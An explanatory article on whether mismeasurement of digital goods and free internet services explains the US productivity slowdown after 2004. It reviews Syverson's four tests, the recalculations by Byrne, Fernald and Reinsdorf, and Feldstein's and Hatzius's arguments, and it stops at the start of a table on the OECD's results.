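# Syverson, Byrne, Fernald, Reinsdorf and the OECD on digital mismeasurement and the productivity slowdown

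## The productivity slowdown and the claim that it was a measurement error

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked, and over the long run its growth limits how fast income per person can rise. In American business outside farming, it grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. Smartphones and social networks spread in that second period, and several economists doubted the figures. They argued that productivity had kept rising and that government statisticians were missing the gains.

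Three studies tested that claim, and all concluded that mismeasurement was far too small to explain the slowdown. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago published *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. David Byrne of the Federal Reserve Board, John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and Marshall Reinsdorf of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016) for the Brookings Institution. Reinsdorf then wrote *Can potential mismeasurement of the digital economy explain the post-crisis slowdown* (2017) with Nadim Ahmad and Jennifer Ribarsky, which Ahmad (2018) lists as a joint IMF and OECD working paper.

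### From spending to productivity

To measure real output, statisticians add up what buyers spend, which gives nominal GDP, and divide it by a price index, the deflator, to remove inflation. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates nominal GDP and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles most of the price indexes, as senior staff of the two agencies explain in *How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases from Quality Change* (Groshen, Moyer and colleagues, 2017).

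An imaginary economy makes only cameras. It sells 100 at $200 in the first year, for $20,000, and 100 at $220 in the second, for $22,000. If the cameras are identical, prices have risen by 10%, so the deflator goes from 1.00 to 1.10 and real output is $22,000 ÷ 1.10 = $20,000, which means no growth. But if the second year's camera has a better lens, which statisticians value at $10, they treat the like-for-like price as $210. Economists call this quality adjustment. The deflator is then 1.05 and real output is about $20,950, a rise of 4.8%. If the statisticians overlooked the lens, they would record all of that growth as inflation.

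If the camera makers worked 500 hours in each year, their labour productivity also rose by 4.8%. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. If better machines account for 1.8 percentage points of the 4.8% rise, TFP grew by 3%. Over long periods, TFP growth mainly reflects innovation in a broad sense.

Consumer surplus, by contrast, is the difference between what a buyer would have paid and the price. A buyer who would have paid $300 for the $220 camera gains $80. GDP by definition includes the $220 but not the $80, and this applied to television sets as much as it does to search engines.

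### The size of the slowdown

Syverson's working paper (2016), an earlier version of the journal article, gives average growth in labour productivity for four periods since the war:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947–73 | 2.7% |
| 1974–94 | about 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005 to third quarter of 2015 | 1.3% |

The table could mean that something went wrong after 2004, or that slow growth has been normal since the early 1970s and the decade of the internet boom was the exception. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, roughly holds the second view. Either way, the drop was large. Syverson calculates that losing 1.5 points of growth a year for 25 years would compound to a 45% difference in income per person. The recession of 2008–09 is an unlikely cause, since Fernald showed that the slowdown began before it. The slowdown also persisted. Syverson (2026) puts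 growth at about 1.5% a year through the 2010s and about 2.2% since the middle of 2022, still well below the rate during the boom.

### The mismeasurement hypothesis

The "mismeasurement hypothesis" is Syverson's name for the claim that much of the slowdown is a statistical illusion. He lists several people who have advanced versions of it, including Martin Feldstein of Harvard, Jan Hatzius and Kris Dawsey of Goldman Sachs, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in their books *Race Against the Machine* and *The Second Machine Age*, and the economic historian Joel Mokyr. He calls their case plausible on its face. The products that spread fastest after 2004 take up much of people's time but cost them little money. People who devote hours a day to something presumably value it, but their spending may reflect very little of that value.

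The error could arise through two channels. In the first, value shifts from prices to consumer surplus. A driver who once bought a $150 navigation device now uses a free map on a phone, which is at least as useful but removes a sale from GDP. If new products carry less of their value in their prices than older products did, growth in measured output will slow while the total benefit to consumers keeps growing. In the second, buyers pay for the product, but the price index used as the deflator misses some of the improvement, as with the overlooked lens, and so understates the quantity.

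Hatzius made the most specific case for the second channel at a Brookings conference in September 2016, transcribed in *Slow Growth in Productivity* (2016). He argued that a technology-driven productivity slump should bring higher inflation, thin profits and weak share prices, especially for technology companies. This had largely happened in the 1970s but not in the 2010s. He also noted that the technology sector had shifted from hardware towards software. Statisticians can count hardware features such as processor speed and storage capacity, but most software has no comparable measure, and without one they tend to assume that quality-adjusted prices have not changed. His *Slides on Productivity Measurement* (2016) show that since 1997 the official price index for computer and electronics manufacturing had fallen steeply, while those for software, data processing and systems design had hardly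 moved. Taken literally, this means that $100 spent on software in 2016 bought no more than it had ten or twenty years before, which Hatzius rightly found hard to believe.

He was more careful about free services. He accepted that nobody can simply add the value of people's time on Facebook to GDP, and suggested treating Facebook and Google Maps as improvements to the phone and internet subscriptions that people pay for. He also agreed with Syverson that technology could not explain the whole slowdown.

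Mokyr made a broader case in an interview for Goldman Sachs' *Picking Apart the Productivity Paradox* (2015). He argued that product innovation, as opposed to cheaper ways of making existing products, had been especially pronounced over the previous twenty years, and that productivity statistics systematically under-record such innovation.

Feldstein wrote in *The U.S. Underestimates Growth* (2015), an opinion article for the *Wall Street Journal*, that pessimists about growth were wrong because official statistics understated it. He made the full argument in *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income, and Productivity* (2017), which appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* as Syverson's article. His main complaint, set out in the working-paper version (2017), is about how the BLS handles changes to a product. For many products, it asks the maker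 how much the new features added to the cost of production and uses that amount to measure the improvement. A product that gets better without costing more to make therefore counts as no better. The problem is worse for entirely new products, such as the early statins, which lower cholesterol. When their patents expired and cheap generic copies appeared, the BLS recorded the fall in price, but it never put a value on the heart attacks that the drugs prevented. Feldstein cites an estimate of some $400 billion in benefits from fewer deaths and lower hospital costs for 2008 alone.

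Groshen and colleagues defend the cost method by arguing that real GDP is meant to track output, and that a feature's production cost is the right measure of output even where it is a poor measure of welfare. This answers part of Feldstein's complaint, but it also means accepting that the figures will never include much of what consumers gain.

Feldstein states that his paper is not about the recent slowdown, dated to 2004, and in a footnote he says that Syverson and Byrne and colleagues show convincingly that free services such as Google do not explain it. But later the same year, in *Reconsidering the Conventional Wisdom about Productivity* (2017), he wrote that both the slow long-run growth and the sharp recent decline needed reconsidering. He consistently argued that the statistics have understated growth for a very long time.

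### The missing output

How much would the statisticians have to have missed? Syverson's answer starts from a counterfactual in which Americans work exactly the hours they did work, recession included, while productivity keeps growing at its 1995–2004 rate. For the economy as a whole, growth after 2004 fell short of that rate by 0.324 percentage points a quarter. There are 43 quarters between the end of 2004 and the third quarter of 2015, and the shortfall compounds:

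1.00324^43 ≈ 1.15

Without the productivity slowdown, output would have been about 15% higher. GDP was then $18.06 trillion a year, so the missing output was $2.7 trillion a year, or $8,400 per person and $21,900 per household.

The 0.324 is partly an estimate. The standard BLS productivity series covers nonfarm business, about three-quarters of GDP. It excludes government and nonprofits because statisticians measure their output largely by the cost of inputs, which leaves almost no room for recorded productivity growth. To cover the whole economy, Syverson combined real GDP with an unpublished BLS series on total hours. He assumed that the last four quarters, for which he had no hours data, followed the business series. His full range of $2.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion comes from varying which productivity series he used and how much of GDP he applied it to.

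| Productivity series | Drop in quarterly growth (points) | Shortfall after 43 quarters | Missing output, applied to all of GDP | Missing output, applied only to the sectors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonfarm business | 0.381 | 17.8% | $3.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| Business including farming | 0.413 | about 19% | $3.5 trillion | about $2.6 trillion |
| Whole economy | 0.324 | 15% | $2.7 trillion | the same |

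The sum is $2.4 trillion if productivity growth did not slow at all in the quarter of the economy outside the series, and $3.5 trillion if it slowed there as much as in business. Syverson used $2.7 trillion, which is towards the low end and makes the hypothesis easier to defend because there is less to explain. The sum rose when he extended the calculation to the end of 2015. His slides for the Brookings conference give about $3 trillion, or $9,200 a person, and the journal article gives "$3 trillion or more".

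Byrne and colleagues also arrive at $3 trillion, but for the business sector alone. They estimate that business productivity grew about 3¼% a year in the boom and then slowed by more than 1¾ points, whereas Syverson's whole-economy series slows by about 1.3 points a year. His slowdown is smaller because his series includes government and other sectors where recorded productivity barely changes, which theirs excludes. Their $3 trillion is 24% of business output, which they put at about $12.5 trillion, so it is a larger percentage of a smaller base than Syverson's. They also use 2009 dollars, which were worth somewhat more than 2015 dollars.

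For measurement error to explain the whole slowdown, the average American in 2015 must have enjoyed $8,400 of benefits that the statistics missed and that had no counterpart in 2004. The surplus people drew from television, email or the early web does not count toward this figure, because they already had it before the slowdown started.

### Why the error has to have grown

Measured growth equals true growth minus whatever the statisticians miss. Suppose that true productivity growth was 4% a year in one decade and 2.5% in the next, and that the statisticians missed one point a year in both. They would have published 3% and then 1.5%. Both figures would be too low, but the 1.5-point fall between them would be correct because the error was the same in both decades. If true growth had instead stayed at 4%, the error would have had to rise from one point a year to 2.5 points to produce the same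 published figures.

All three studies depend on whether measurement error grew. Byrne and colleagues found substantial mismeasurement but no sign that it had worsened enough to explain the slowdown. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that any error was too small to explain it. Even if the understatement had started from zero, it could not have grown by more than its present size. This does not refute Feldstein's long-run argument, because understating annual growth by a steady one percentage point adds up to more than a fifth of income over twenty years without producing a slowdown.

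The error was probably already large before 2004. Byrne and colleagues note that mobile phones and video recorders entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by about 80%. In the 1990s the Boskin Commission, a panel of economists advising the Senate, estimated that the index missed quality gains worth half a percentage point a year or more. In the Goldman Sachs collection, Gordon argued that the statistics may have missed more in the first half of the twentieth century, when cars replaced horses and infant mortality fell sharply. Groshen and colleagues, using estimates by outside experts, found that faulty price indexes understated real growth by less than half a percentage point a year and that this error was fairly stable over time.

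Hatzius reasonably answered that the total error can grow even if the bias within each sector stays the same, as long as the badly measured sectors expand. This is because each sector's bias is multiplied by its share of the economy. But by his own estimate, software and digital products made up only about 4% of business output in 2016. If the official indexes understate the fall in these products' prices by 5 percentage points a year, the economy-wide error is 0.2 points; if by 10, it is 0.4. Some of that error existed before 2004, so only the increase since then could help explain the slowdown of about 1.5 points.

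He had more success with health care. The economist Alan Blinder likes to ask audiences whether they would rather have today's care at today's prices or 1975 care at 1975 prices, and most choose today's. If they are right, the whole rise in medical prices since then, about 5% a year, was unrecorded improvement. Health care was 8% of GDP in 1975 and 18% in 2016, so the error would have grown from 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year. But that increase took four decades, and only the part after 2004 can help explain the slowdown.

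## Syverson's four tests against aggregate data

If the statistics had missed $3 trillion of output, other data should show signs of it. Productivity growth should have slowed more in countries that use more digital technology, and people should place a very high value on internet services. The technology sector's true growth should be far above its recorded growth, and wages should have risen relative to output. Syverson set out these four predictions in *Does mismeasurement explain low productivity growth?* (2017), and his 2017 article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives checks each against published data.

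### Slowdowns across countries

Digital products spread faster in some countries than in others. If they led statisticians to miss output, recorded productivity growth should have fallen most in the countries that used or produced the most of them. Syverson used OECD data for 30 countries to compare average growth in output per hour in 1995–2004 with 2005–15. Growth slowed in every country except Spain, and the average fell from 2.3% to 1.1% a year. Excluding the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, the average drop is still 0.9 percentage points.

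He then checked whether the size of a country's slowdown was related to two measures of digital intensity. The first was the share of households with broadband in 2007, available for 25 of the countries. The second was the ICT industries' share of value added (sales minus inputs bought from other firms) in 2011, available for 24. Broadband had practically no relationship with the slowdown. Its coefficient was -0.0003, so ten extra percentage points of broadband use went with a slowdown 0.003 points deeper. The coefficient for ICT production was -0.123, which is statistically insignificant with a standard error of 0.101. It shrank to -0.054 when he dropped Ireland, where ICT's share was double the average.

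With so few countries, a result near zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard error on the broadband coefficient is 0.009, so for two countries 50 percentage points apart in broadband use, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their growth changes runs from about -0.9 to +0.9 points a year. Suppose half the households in the average country had broadband and unmeasured gains rose in proportion to use. If those gains explained the entire 1.2-point slowdown, the 50-point gap would produce a 1.2-point difference, which is outside the interval. If they explained half the slowdown, the difference would be 0.6 points, which is inside it.

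The production measure is even less informative. ICT made up about 6% of value added in the average country, so if mismeasurement explained the whole slowdown in proportion to that share, each extra percentage point of ICT share would go with a slowdown 0.2 points larger. Syverson's estimate is consistent with both 0.2 and zero.

Productivity growth also slowed for reasons particular to each country, and national statistical offices adjust prices for quality in different ways. A comparison within one country avoids the differences in price adjustment. Syverson cites a 2015 IMF working paper by Roberto Cardarelli and Lusine Lusinyan, who compared American states and found that the slowdown in TFP was unrelated to how much ICT a state used or produced.

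### What people would pay for the internet

People pay for the internet connection they need to use a search engine or a social network, so the surplus they get from the connection should include most of what they get from free services. Syverson collected published estimates of that surplus and extended them to 2015.

Most of the surplus estimates were small. Shane Greenstein and Ryan McDevitt (2009) estimated that households switching from dial-up to broadband gained a surplus worth 31–47% of the extra revenue, or $17–26 billion at 2015 revenues. Mark Dutz, Jonathan Orszag and Robert Willig (2009) found a surplus of $20 billion in 2005 and $32 billion in 2008, which would have reached $96 billion in 2015 at the same growth rate. Work by Gregory Rosston, Scott Savage and Donald Waldman (2010) implies $54–73 billion, and household data from Aviv Nevo, John Turner and Jonathan Williams (2015)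 imply at most $132 billion. Even the largest of these figures is less than 5% of the missing output. But the studies cover household broadband and their estimates date from 2012 at the latest, so they probably leave out much of what people gained from smartphones.

Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow (2006) got a much larger number by counting time as part of the price. Someone who spends hours online gives up other uses of those hours, even if the service is free. In 2005 the internet's share of people's time was 30 times its share of their spending. Goolsbee and Klenow concluded that its surplus could be as high as 3% of "full income", meaning money income plus the value of leisure time. Syverson applied that 3% to both ends of the slowdown:

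| | 2004 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable income per person | $30,700 | $42,100 |
| Leisure hours per day | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| Hourly wage after tax | $18.19 | $22.08 |
| Value of a year's leisure | about $73,000 | about $87,000 |
| Full income per person | $103,800 | $129,100 |
| 3% of full income, in 2015 dollars | $3,800 | $3,900 |
| People with broadband at home | 35 million | 257 million |
| Total surplus | $132 billion | $995 billion |

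The gain since 2004 is $863 billion, or 29% of the missing output. (The 2016 working paper put the gain at $842 billion, against missing output of $2.7 trillion.) The surplus per user hardly changes between the two years, so almost all of the gain comes from 222 million more people having broadband.

The $863 billion estimate, the largest in the literature, could be too high or too low. Syverson valued every leisure hour at the full wage, although someone who goes online instead of watching television gains only the difference in value between the two. He also assumed that 12% of people had broadband in 2004. Robert Gordon gives 29% of households for that year, which would cut the gain to about $670 billion. On the other hand, the 3% reflects how people spent their time in 2005, because Syverson had no comparable later data. If that share had doubled by 2015, the gain would be about $1.9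 trillion, or more than 60% of the missing output.

In a comment printed with the paper by Byrne and colleagues, Gordon divided the earlier $842 billion among broadband users and assumed that each spent one more hour online per day than in 2004. That gave $9 an hour, well below the after-tax wage. He thought the lower value was sensible because only half the population has a job and people often go online while doing something else. He concluded that the surplus offset 0.6 points of a 1.8-point slowdown in business productivity. He rounded up slightly, since $842 billion is 28% of his $3 trillion and 28% of 1.8 is 0.5. He thought Byrne and colleagues had been too dismissive in relying on a lower estimate, 0.3 points a year, from Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh.

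David Romer, an economist at Berkeley, argued instead that the authors had conceded too much. He said that what matters for growth is whether recent inventions added more surplus than earlier ones, which had added enormous amounts. Gordon's comment gives two examples. Free television reached almost every American home between 1950 and 1955, and GDP put no value on the earlier arrival of running water.

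Gordon's figures on internet access strengthen Romer's argument. The share of households online rose from 5% in 1995 to 56% in 2004, but only to 75% by 2013. If surplus grows with the number of people connected, as it does in Syverson's calculation, it grew faster during the productivity boom than after it. Adding it to both periods would make the slowdown larger, unless the benefit to each user increased a great deal after 2004. Faster connections and smartphones may have caused such an increase, but this would need to be shown.

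Robert Hall of Stanford objected to the whole exercise because, he said, speakers were conflating consumer surplus with productivity, which surplus cannot measure. In the camera economy described earlier, a craze for photography might raise what a buyer would pay for a camera from $300 to $400. The buyer's surplus would rise by $100, but the factory would make as many cameras per hour as before. On this view, a large enough surplus from the internet could rule out a slowdown in living standards but not in productivity.

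Free services don't necessarily generate exceptional surplus, either. Justin Wolfers suggested, half in jest, that IKEA's arrival in the United States had done more for consumers than Facebook. Syverson adds that people need phones and data plans to use free services, and that the companies selling those can charge more because of this. To the extent that they do, GDP already includes the value of the free services.

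#### Choice experiments

Later researchers used choice experiments, which ask people directly whether they would keep a service or give it up for a sum of money. Researchers vary the sum to estimate what the service is worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, concluded that digital goods had brought large gains that GDP and productivity figures miss. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, used such valuations to build a supplement to GDP that includes the benefits of new and free goods. They estimate that Facebook adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth and that smartphone improvements add about 0.63.

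These estimates weaken Syverson's second test. His largest estimate, $863 billion, is 4.8% of 2015 GDP, or a little over 0.4 points a year across eleven years, and the smartphone figure alone is larger than that. If smartphones and Facebook together added 0.7 points a year to American welfare throughout the slowdown, and nothing comparable had gone unrecorded before 2004, they would offset nearly half of the 1.5-point drop.

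The second condition is hard to accept, because mobile phones, email and search engines all spread during the boom, and a fair comparison would have to value them in the same way. Hall's objection also stands, because GDP-B measures welfare. The experiments give good reason to think that living standards have risen faster than GDP suggests, but they don't show that productivity growth never slowed.

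### The implied growth of digital industries

Some industries must have produced the missing output, and Syverson assigned it to those that proponents of the hypothesis usually have in mind. He defined them broadly as makers of computers and electronics, computer systems designers, and the whole information sector, which includes telecommunications, software, film and radio. In 2004 these industries accounted for 7.7% of GDP.

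Their value added grew from $813 billion in 2004, in 2015 dollars, to $1,384 billion in 2015, a rise of 70%. If they had also produced the missing $3 trillion, the sum would be:

($1,384 billion + $3,000 billion) ÷ $813 billion ≈ 5.4

That is growth of about 440%, more than six times the recorded growth. The working paper also reports 440%, but its figures of $4.10 trillion and $854.5 billion imply 380%, compared with recorded growth of 64%.

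These industries employed only 3.2% more people in 2015 than in 2004, so value added per worker would have had to rise by 415%. (The article's introduction gives 363%, the working paper's figure.) Makers of durable goods, the strongest performers of the boom, achieved an increase of 83% between 1995 and 2004. The prices of digital products would have had to fall by roughly 70% over the eleven years, but the official index fell by 14%.

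Other businesses buy much of what these industries sell, and some of the unmeasured gains might appear in those businesses instead. To allow for this, Syverson repeated the calculation with total revenue in place of value added. To explain the slowdown, the industries' real revenue would have had to more than triple, but it rose by 42%.

The gains could also lie outside the digital industries. Health care is the obvious candidate, but Syverson found only mixed evidence that information technology had made it more productive. Labour productivity growth also slowed in all six of the broad sectors for which he had data. These included utilities, retail and mining, and badly measured software doesn't easily explain the slowdown in mining.

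This test is strong against the claim that mismeasurement explains all of the missing output, but much weaker against more modest claims. To supply a third of the missing output, the digital industries would have had to grow by 190%, which is still hard to believe. To supply a tenth, they would have had to grow by about 107% instead of 70%, with prices falling by around 3% a year instead of 1.4%. An error of that size is quite possible, given the nearly flat official price indexes for software that Hatzius complained about.

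Syverson also looked at the deflator for the whole nonfarm business sector. If it had begun to miss more quality improvements after 2004, recorded inflation should have risen, other things being equal. It rose only from 0.36% to 0.41% a quarter. Compounded over 44 quarters, the difference is 2.3%, which would explain about an eighth of the slowdown even if all of it were error. This check is suggestive at best, because a fall in true inflation could have offset the effect of a larger error.

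### Income against product

Gross domestic income (GDI) is the total of wages, profits, production taxes and depreciation. It should equal GDP, since every dollar spent on output becomes income for somebody. In practice the two differ a little, because statisticians compile them from different sources. Free products might widen the difference. When a company pays programmers to write an app it gives away, their wages enter GDI but no sale enters GDP.

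Income exceeded product during the slowdown, by $903 billion in total from 2005 to 2015, or about 0.5% of GDP a year. Syverson found two problems with reading this as a sign of unmeasured output. First, the excess began in 1998 and averaged 0.6% of GDP a year through 2004, while productivity was booming. Second, if companies were paying staff to make free products, labour's share of income should have risen. Instead it fell by 1.8 percentage points between 2004 and 2015, while the share of net operating surplus (broadly, profits and other returns to capital) rose by 1.5 points. Profits also tended to be high in years when the excess was larger.

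The test can detect only some kinds of unmeasured output. It picks up the cost of making free products but not their value to users, and an app that is cheap to make may be worth far more to its users than the wages that went into it. The test can also miss the many free services funded by advertising, because the ad sales offset the wages.

The data are also fragile, since the excess is a small difference between two large totals. In Syverson's working paper, income exceeded product by $115 billion in 2001 but by only $9 billion in 2004, and product exceeded income from 2007 to 2010. Still, in both the working paper and the updated article, the excess starts in 1998 and is larger on average before 2005 than after. But revisions to the spending side of the accounts can be substantial, and Feldstein notes in the same issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives that almost all those made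 between 1959 and 1998 were upward. An upward revision to GDP that left income unchanged would shrink the excess and could move its starting date.

### Syverson's verdict

Syverson considers none of the four results decisive on its own. He calls the evidence on countries and on income "flatly inconsistent" with the mismeasurement hypothesis, and uses the other two tests to show how large a gap mismeasurement would have to explain. The evidence on size is arguably stronger, because no plausible correction to the digital industries comes near $3 trillion. The comparison of countries leaves room for mismeasurement to explain perhaps half the slowdown, and the income figures are open to revision.

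He also suggests, purely as speculation, that free services could have caused a real slowdown. If employees spent more and more of the working day on social networks, they would enjoy more surplus but produce less per hour. He accepts that measurement may well have deteriorated for particular products, but thinks it probable that "much if not most of the productivity slowdown" really happened.

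## Recalculating output with corrected prices and free services

Syverson asked whether measurement error could plausibly be as large as the missing output. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf instead put better figures into the parts of the national accounts that statisticians were most likely to have got wrong, then recalculated business productivity growth before and after 2004.

### Computers, software and intangibles

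The official price index for computers fell by 19.3% a year in 1995–2004 but by only 6.6% a year in 2004–14. Some of that slowdown looked wrong. Around 2000, the quality-adjusted index for personal computers fell 15 to 20 percentage points a year faster than the average price of a machine, and that gap was the recorded improvement in quality. After 2010 the gap disappeared, so the index no longer recorded any improvement.

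Imports were one reason the official indexes understated the fall in computer prices. From 1995 the index for imported computers fell 14 points a year more slowly than the index for American-made ones, yet imports grew from 50% to 90% of the market. If both indexes were right, buyers kept switching to imports even as they became relatively more expensive. Another reason was that the BLS adjusted for quality mainly by using technical features such as a processor's clock speed. Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had found that processor prices fell more than 20 points a year faster when they used scores on real computing tasks instead. Byrne and colleagues combined this result with the processor's share of a computer's value and inferred that the official index missed about 4 points a year of improvement in personal computers.

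With these corrections, and similar ones for servers and disk drives, computer prices fell by 27.3% a year before 2004 and 18.6% a year after. The official index was off by 8 points a year in the first period and 12 in the second, so the critics were right that measurement had got worse, at least for computer prices.

GDP counts only what a country produces. If the statistics miss an improvement in an imported computer that an American firm buys, they understate both investment and imports. GDP adds investment and subtracts imports, so the errors cancel. Domestic production of computer and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. Roughly, an 8-point error on 2.9% of output lowers measured growth by 0.23 percentage points, while a 12-point error on 0.5% lowers it by 0.06. The full calculation, which covers the whole of each period and includes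 semiconductors, gives 0.27 and 0.13 points.

The next corrections are more speculative. Official prices for most specialised electronics, such as laboratory and military equipment, had risen since the late 1990s, although these products contain much the same components as computers. Byrne and colleagues removed about a third of the difference between this price trend and that of computers. Software that firms write for themselves or commission has no observed price, so Byrne and colleagues gave packaged software prices a one-third weight in its price index. Finally, they added estimates of investment in training, reorganisation, branding and other intangibles, which are lasting assets without physical form. GDP already includes investment in software and research.

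| Correction to annual labour productivity growth (points) | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, communications equipment, semiconductors | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Specialised equipment and software | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Further intangible investment | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| **Subtotal** | **+0.49** | **+0.18** |
| Quality of internet access | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| E-commerce | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Globalisation | −0.10 | −0.02 |
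| Fracking | 0 | +0.05 |
| **Total** | **+0.42** | **+0.29** |

The corrections in the upper half add 0.31 points more to growth before 2004 than after, which makes the slowdown larger. Those in the lower half offset about 0.2 points of this. Together, the corrections increase the slowdown from 1.82 points a year to about 1.95.

The globalisation entry is negative because the official figures overstated growth. When a firm switches from an American supplier to a cheaper Chinese one, the price indexes miss the saving, so statisticians underestimate the volume of imports and overestimate domestic output. The effect was largest around 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization. For fracking, Byrne and colleagues assumed that oil and gas wells, about 0.5% of business output, improved by 10% a year more than the statistics show, which adds 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

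For e-commerce, they used a formula by the economist Robert Feenstra. If new varieties of a product take a share *n* of sales, the true price level is the recorded one multiplied by

(1 − n)^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how readily buyers switch between varieties. In 2000, obscure titles that people could find only online made up 2.35% of book sales. With σ at 4, the correction is 0.9765^(1/3) ≈ 0.992, so book prices were really 0.8% lower. Treating online shopping itself as a new variety lowers retail prices by 0.15 points a year after 2004 and by 0.08 before. Goods are only about a quarter of business output, which shrinks these figures to 0.04 and 0.02.

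To test the effect of a larger error in software prices, Byrne and colleagues assumed that true prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than the official index, but only after 2004. This assumption, which is close to what Hatzius suspected, added only 0.1 percentage points to labour productivity growth.

The result depends heavily on the shift to imports, which Martin Baily of the Brookings Institution questioned in his comment. Americans still design many of the chips and phones that factories abroad produce, so some of the improvement may belong in American output. Multinationals also have tax reasons to report profits elsewhere. Reinsdorf replied that official research put the output displaced in this way at roughly 1% of GDP, which he regarded as an upper bound. That is small compared with the missing output, which equals 24% of business output. Robert Gordon's comment raised the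 opposite possibility, that the correction was too small. William Nordhaus had estimated that the price of computing power fell by 57.5% a year in 1990–2002, about twice as fast as in the corrected index. If Nordhaus was right, the official figures understated the boom by even more, and the true slowdown was larger.

### Why better capital goods do little for TFP

Because TFP growth leaves out the contribution of better machines, errors in the prices of capital goods affect it twice, in opposite directions.

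Suppose that from some date onwards the statisticians miss *q* points a year of investment growth, and that the country makes all its own capital goods. If investment is a share *s_I* of output, true output grows *s_I* × *q* faster than recorded. In the long run the capital stock grows as fast as investment, so capital input also grows *q* points faster. Its contribution to output is capital's share of income, *s_K*, times *q*. This leaves:

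change in TFP growth = s_I q − s_K q = (s_I − s_K) q

In practice capital's share of income is larger than investment's share of output, so the correction eventually lowers TFP growth. For example, if the shares were 35% and 20% and statisticians understated investment growth by 2 points, output would grow 0.4 points faster than recorded, but capital would account for 0.7 points more growth, so TFP growth would be 0.3 points lower. The effect is positive at first because new investment takes time to build up the capital stock. In this example, TFP growth starts 0.4 points higher than recorded, and the gain disappears once capital is growing about 1.1 points faster than recorded. For imported machines, the correction adds to capital but not to output, so there is no initial gain.

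In the actual data, correcting equipment, software and intangibles lowers TFP growth by 0.08 percentage points in 1995–2004 and by 0.12 in 2004–14, so the slowdown grows slightly, from 1.33 points to 1.37. The corrections for e-commerce, internet access, globalisation and fracking carry through fully to TFP growth and reduce the slowdown to about 1.2 points.

### Free services and the edge of the market

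Byrne and colleagues deliberately left out most of the value of Google and Facebook because they class it as nonmarket production, meaning what households produce for themselves with their own time and the goods they buy. They took the idea from a 1965 model by the economist Gary Becker. For example, a family combines a football, which GDP counts, with an afternoon of its own time to produce a game, which GDP doesn't count. An internet subscription is like the football. If better websites make an evening online more enjoyable, the household has become better at producing leisure, but no firm's output per hour has risen.

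Activities have always moved between market and nonmarket production. Households took over work that paid servants once did, and tax software later replaced some paid tax preparers. Byrne and colleagues support separate accounts for nonmarket production but would keep it out of the productivity figures, which would otherwise depend on a model of what people's time is worth. They also point out that nonmarket gains don't raise tax revenue or improve the government's budget.

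National accountants treat advertising-funded television as an intermediate input, a product that other firms use up in making their own, so its programmes do not add to GDP as they would if viewers paid for them as household consumption. Baily noted that countries which financed television through licence fees counted it in final output.

Leonard Nakamura and Rachel Soloveichik proposed treating free content as barter, in which households give their attention to advertisements in exchange for entertainment, valued at what it cost to provide. This raises the level of American GDP by about 0.5% but hardly affects growth. Advertising is 1.3% of business output and grew about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest, so the adjustment adds 0.013 × 0.5, or less than 0.01 points, to annual growth. Much of the growth in online advertising replaced advertising in newspapers and other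 older media. Even if online advertisements really cost half as much as traditional ones of the same quality, the adjustment adds only about 0.025 points. In later work, Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik again found that including free content raises growth, but not nearly enough to reverse the slowdown.

This method was likely to produce only a small correction, because it values free content at what it costs to produce. Facebook's users write most of what other users read, so that cost is low however much people enjoy the content. Estimates based on the time people spend online avoid this problem, but adding all of Brynjolfsson and Oh's 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth would offset only a sixth of the slowdown.

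*A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) considers who produces a free service, and values Facebook as something that households produce for themselves. It estimates that including Facebook would change American growth in 2004–17 by between −0.04 and about +0.2 percentage points a year. The upper figure is large for a single website, but the estimates vary widely with the method and assumptions.

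### The errors that remain

Baily had expected computer prices and free services to explain a significant part of the slowdown, and the study changed his mind. But he warned that a casual reader might wrongly conclude that the statistics were sound. Health care worried him most. New scanners, operations and devices arrive constantly. Researchers had made progress in measuring the benefits of new drugs, but the statistics missed improvements in hospital care. Sichel gave the same warning in the discussion and extended it to education and technology.

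Hatzius had argued that badly measured industries could enlarge the total error simply by growing. Their share of business output rose by about 10 percentage points between 1987 and 2013, and their recorded TFP growth was about zero, compared with 2% a year in other industries. If their true TFP growth was just as fast, the shift would have hidden 0.2 percentage points of growth a year by 2013. Only about half of the shift came after 1998, so it could explain perhaps 0.1 points of the slowdown. When Byrne and colleagues held each industry's weight at its 1987 level, the difference was even smaller. About two-thirds of industries slowed down, including retail and wholesale trade, where output is comparatively easy to measure.

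John Haltiwanger, an economist at the University of Maryland, found the retail figures puzzling. Data on individual firms showed that large chains were still replacing single shops and were still far more productive, which should have kept productivity rising. So there is some doubt even about the better-measured industries. Doubt about technology has also grown, because software and specialised equipment, the hardest categories to price, reached 68% of investment in information technology after 2004. Byrne said in the discussion that this made the estimate less certain, but not necessarily too low.

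### The OECD's calculations

The OECD tested the hypothesis for rich countries generally, and the negative verdict of Ahmad and colleagues covers TFP as well as GDP. Slides by Ahmad (2018), in *Measuring GDP in a Digitalised Economy*, set out the OECD's results in five areas:

| Area | What the statistics might miss | Result |
|---|---|---|
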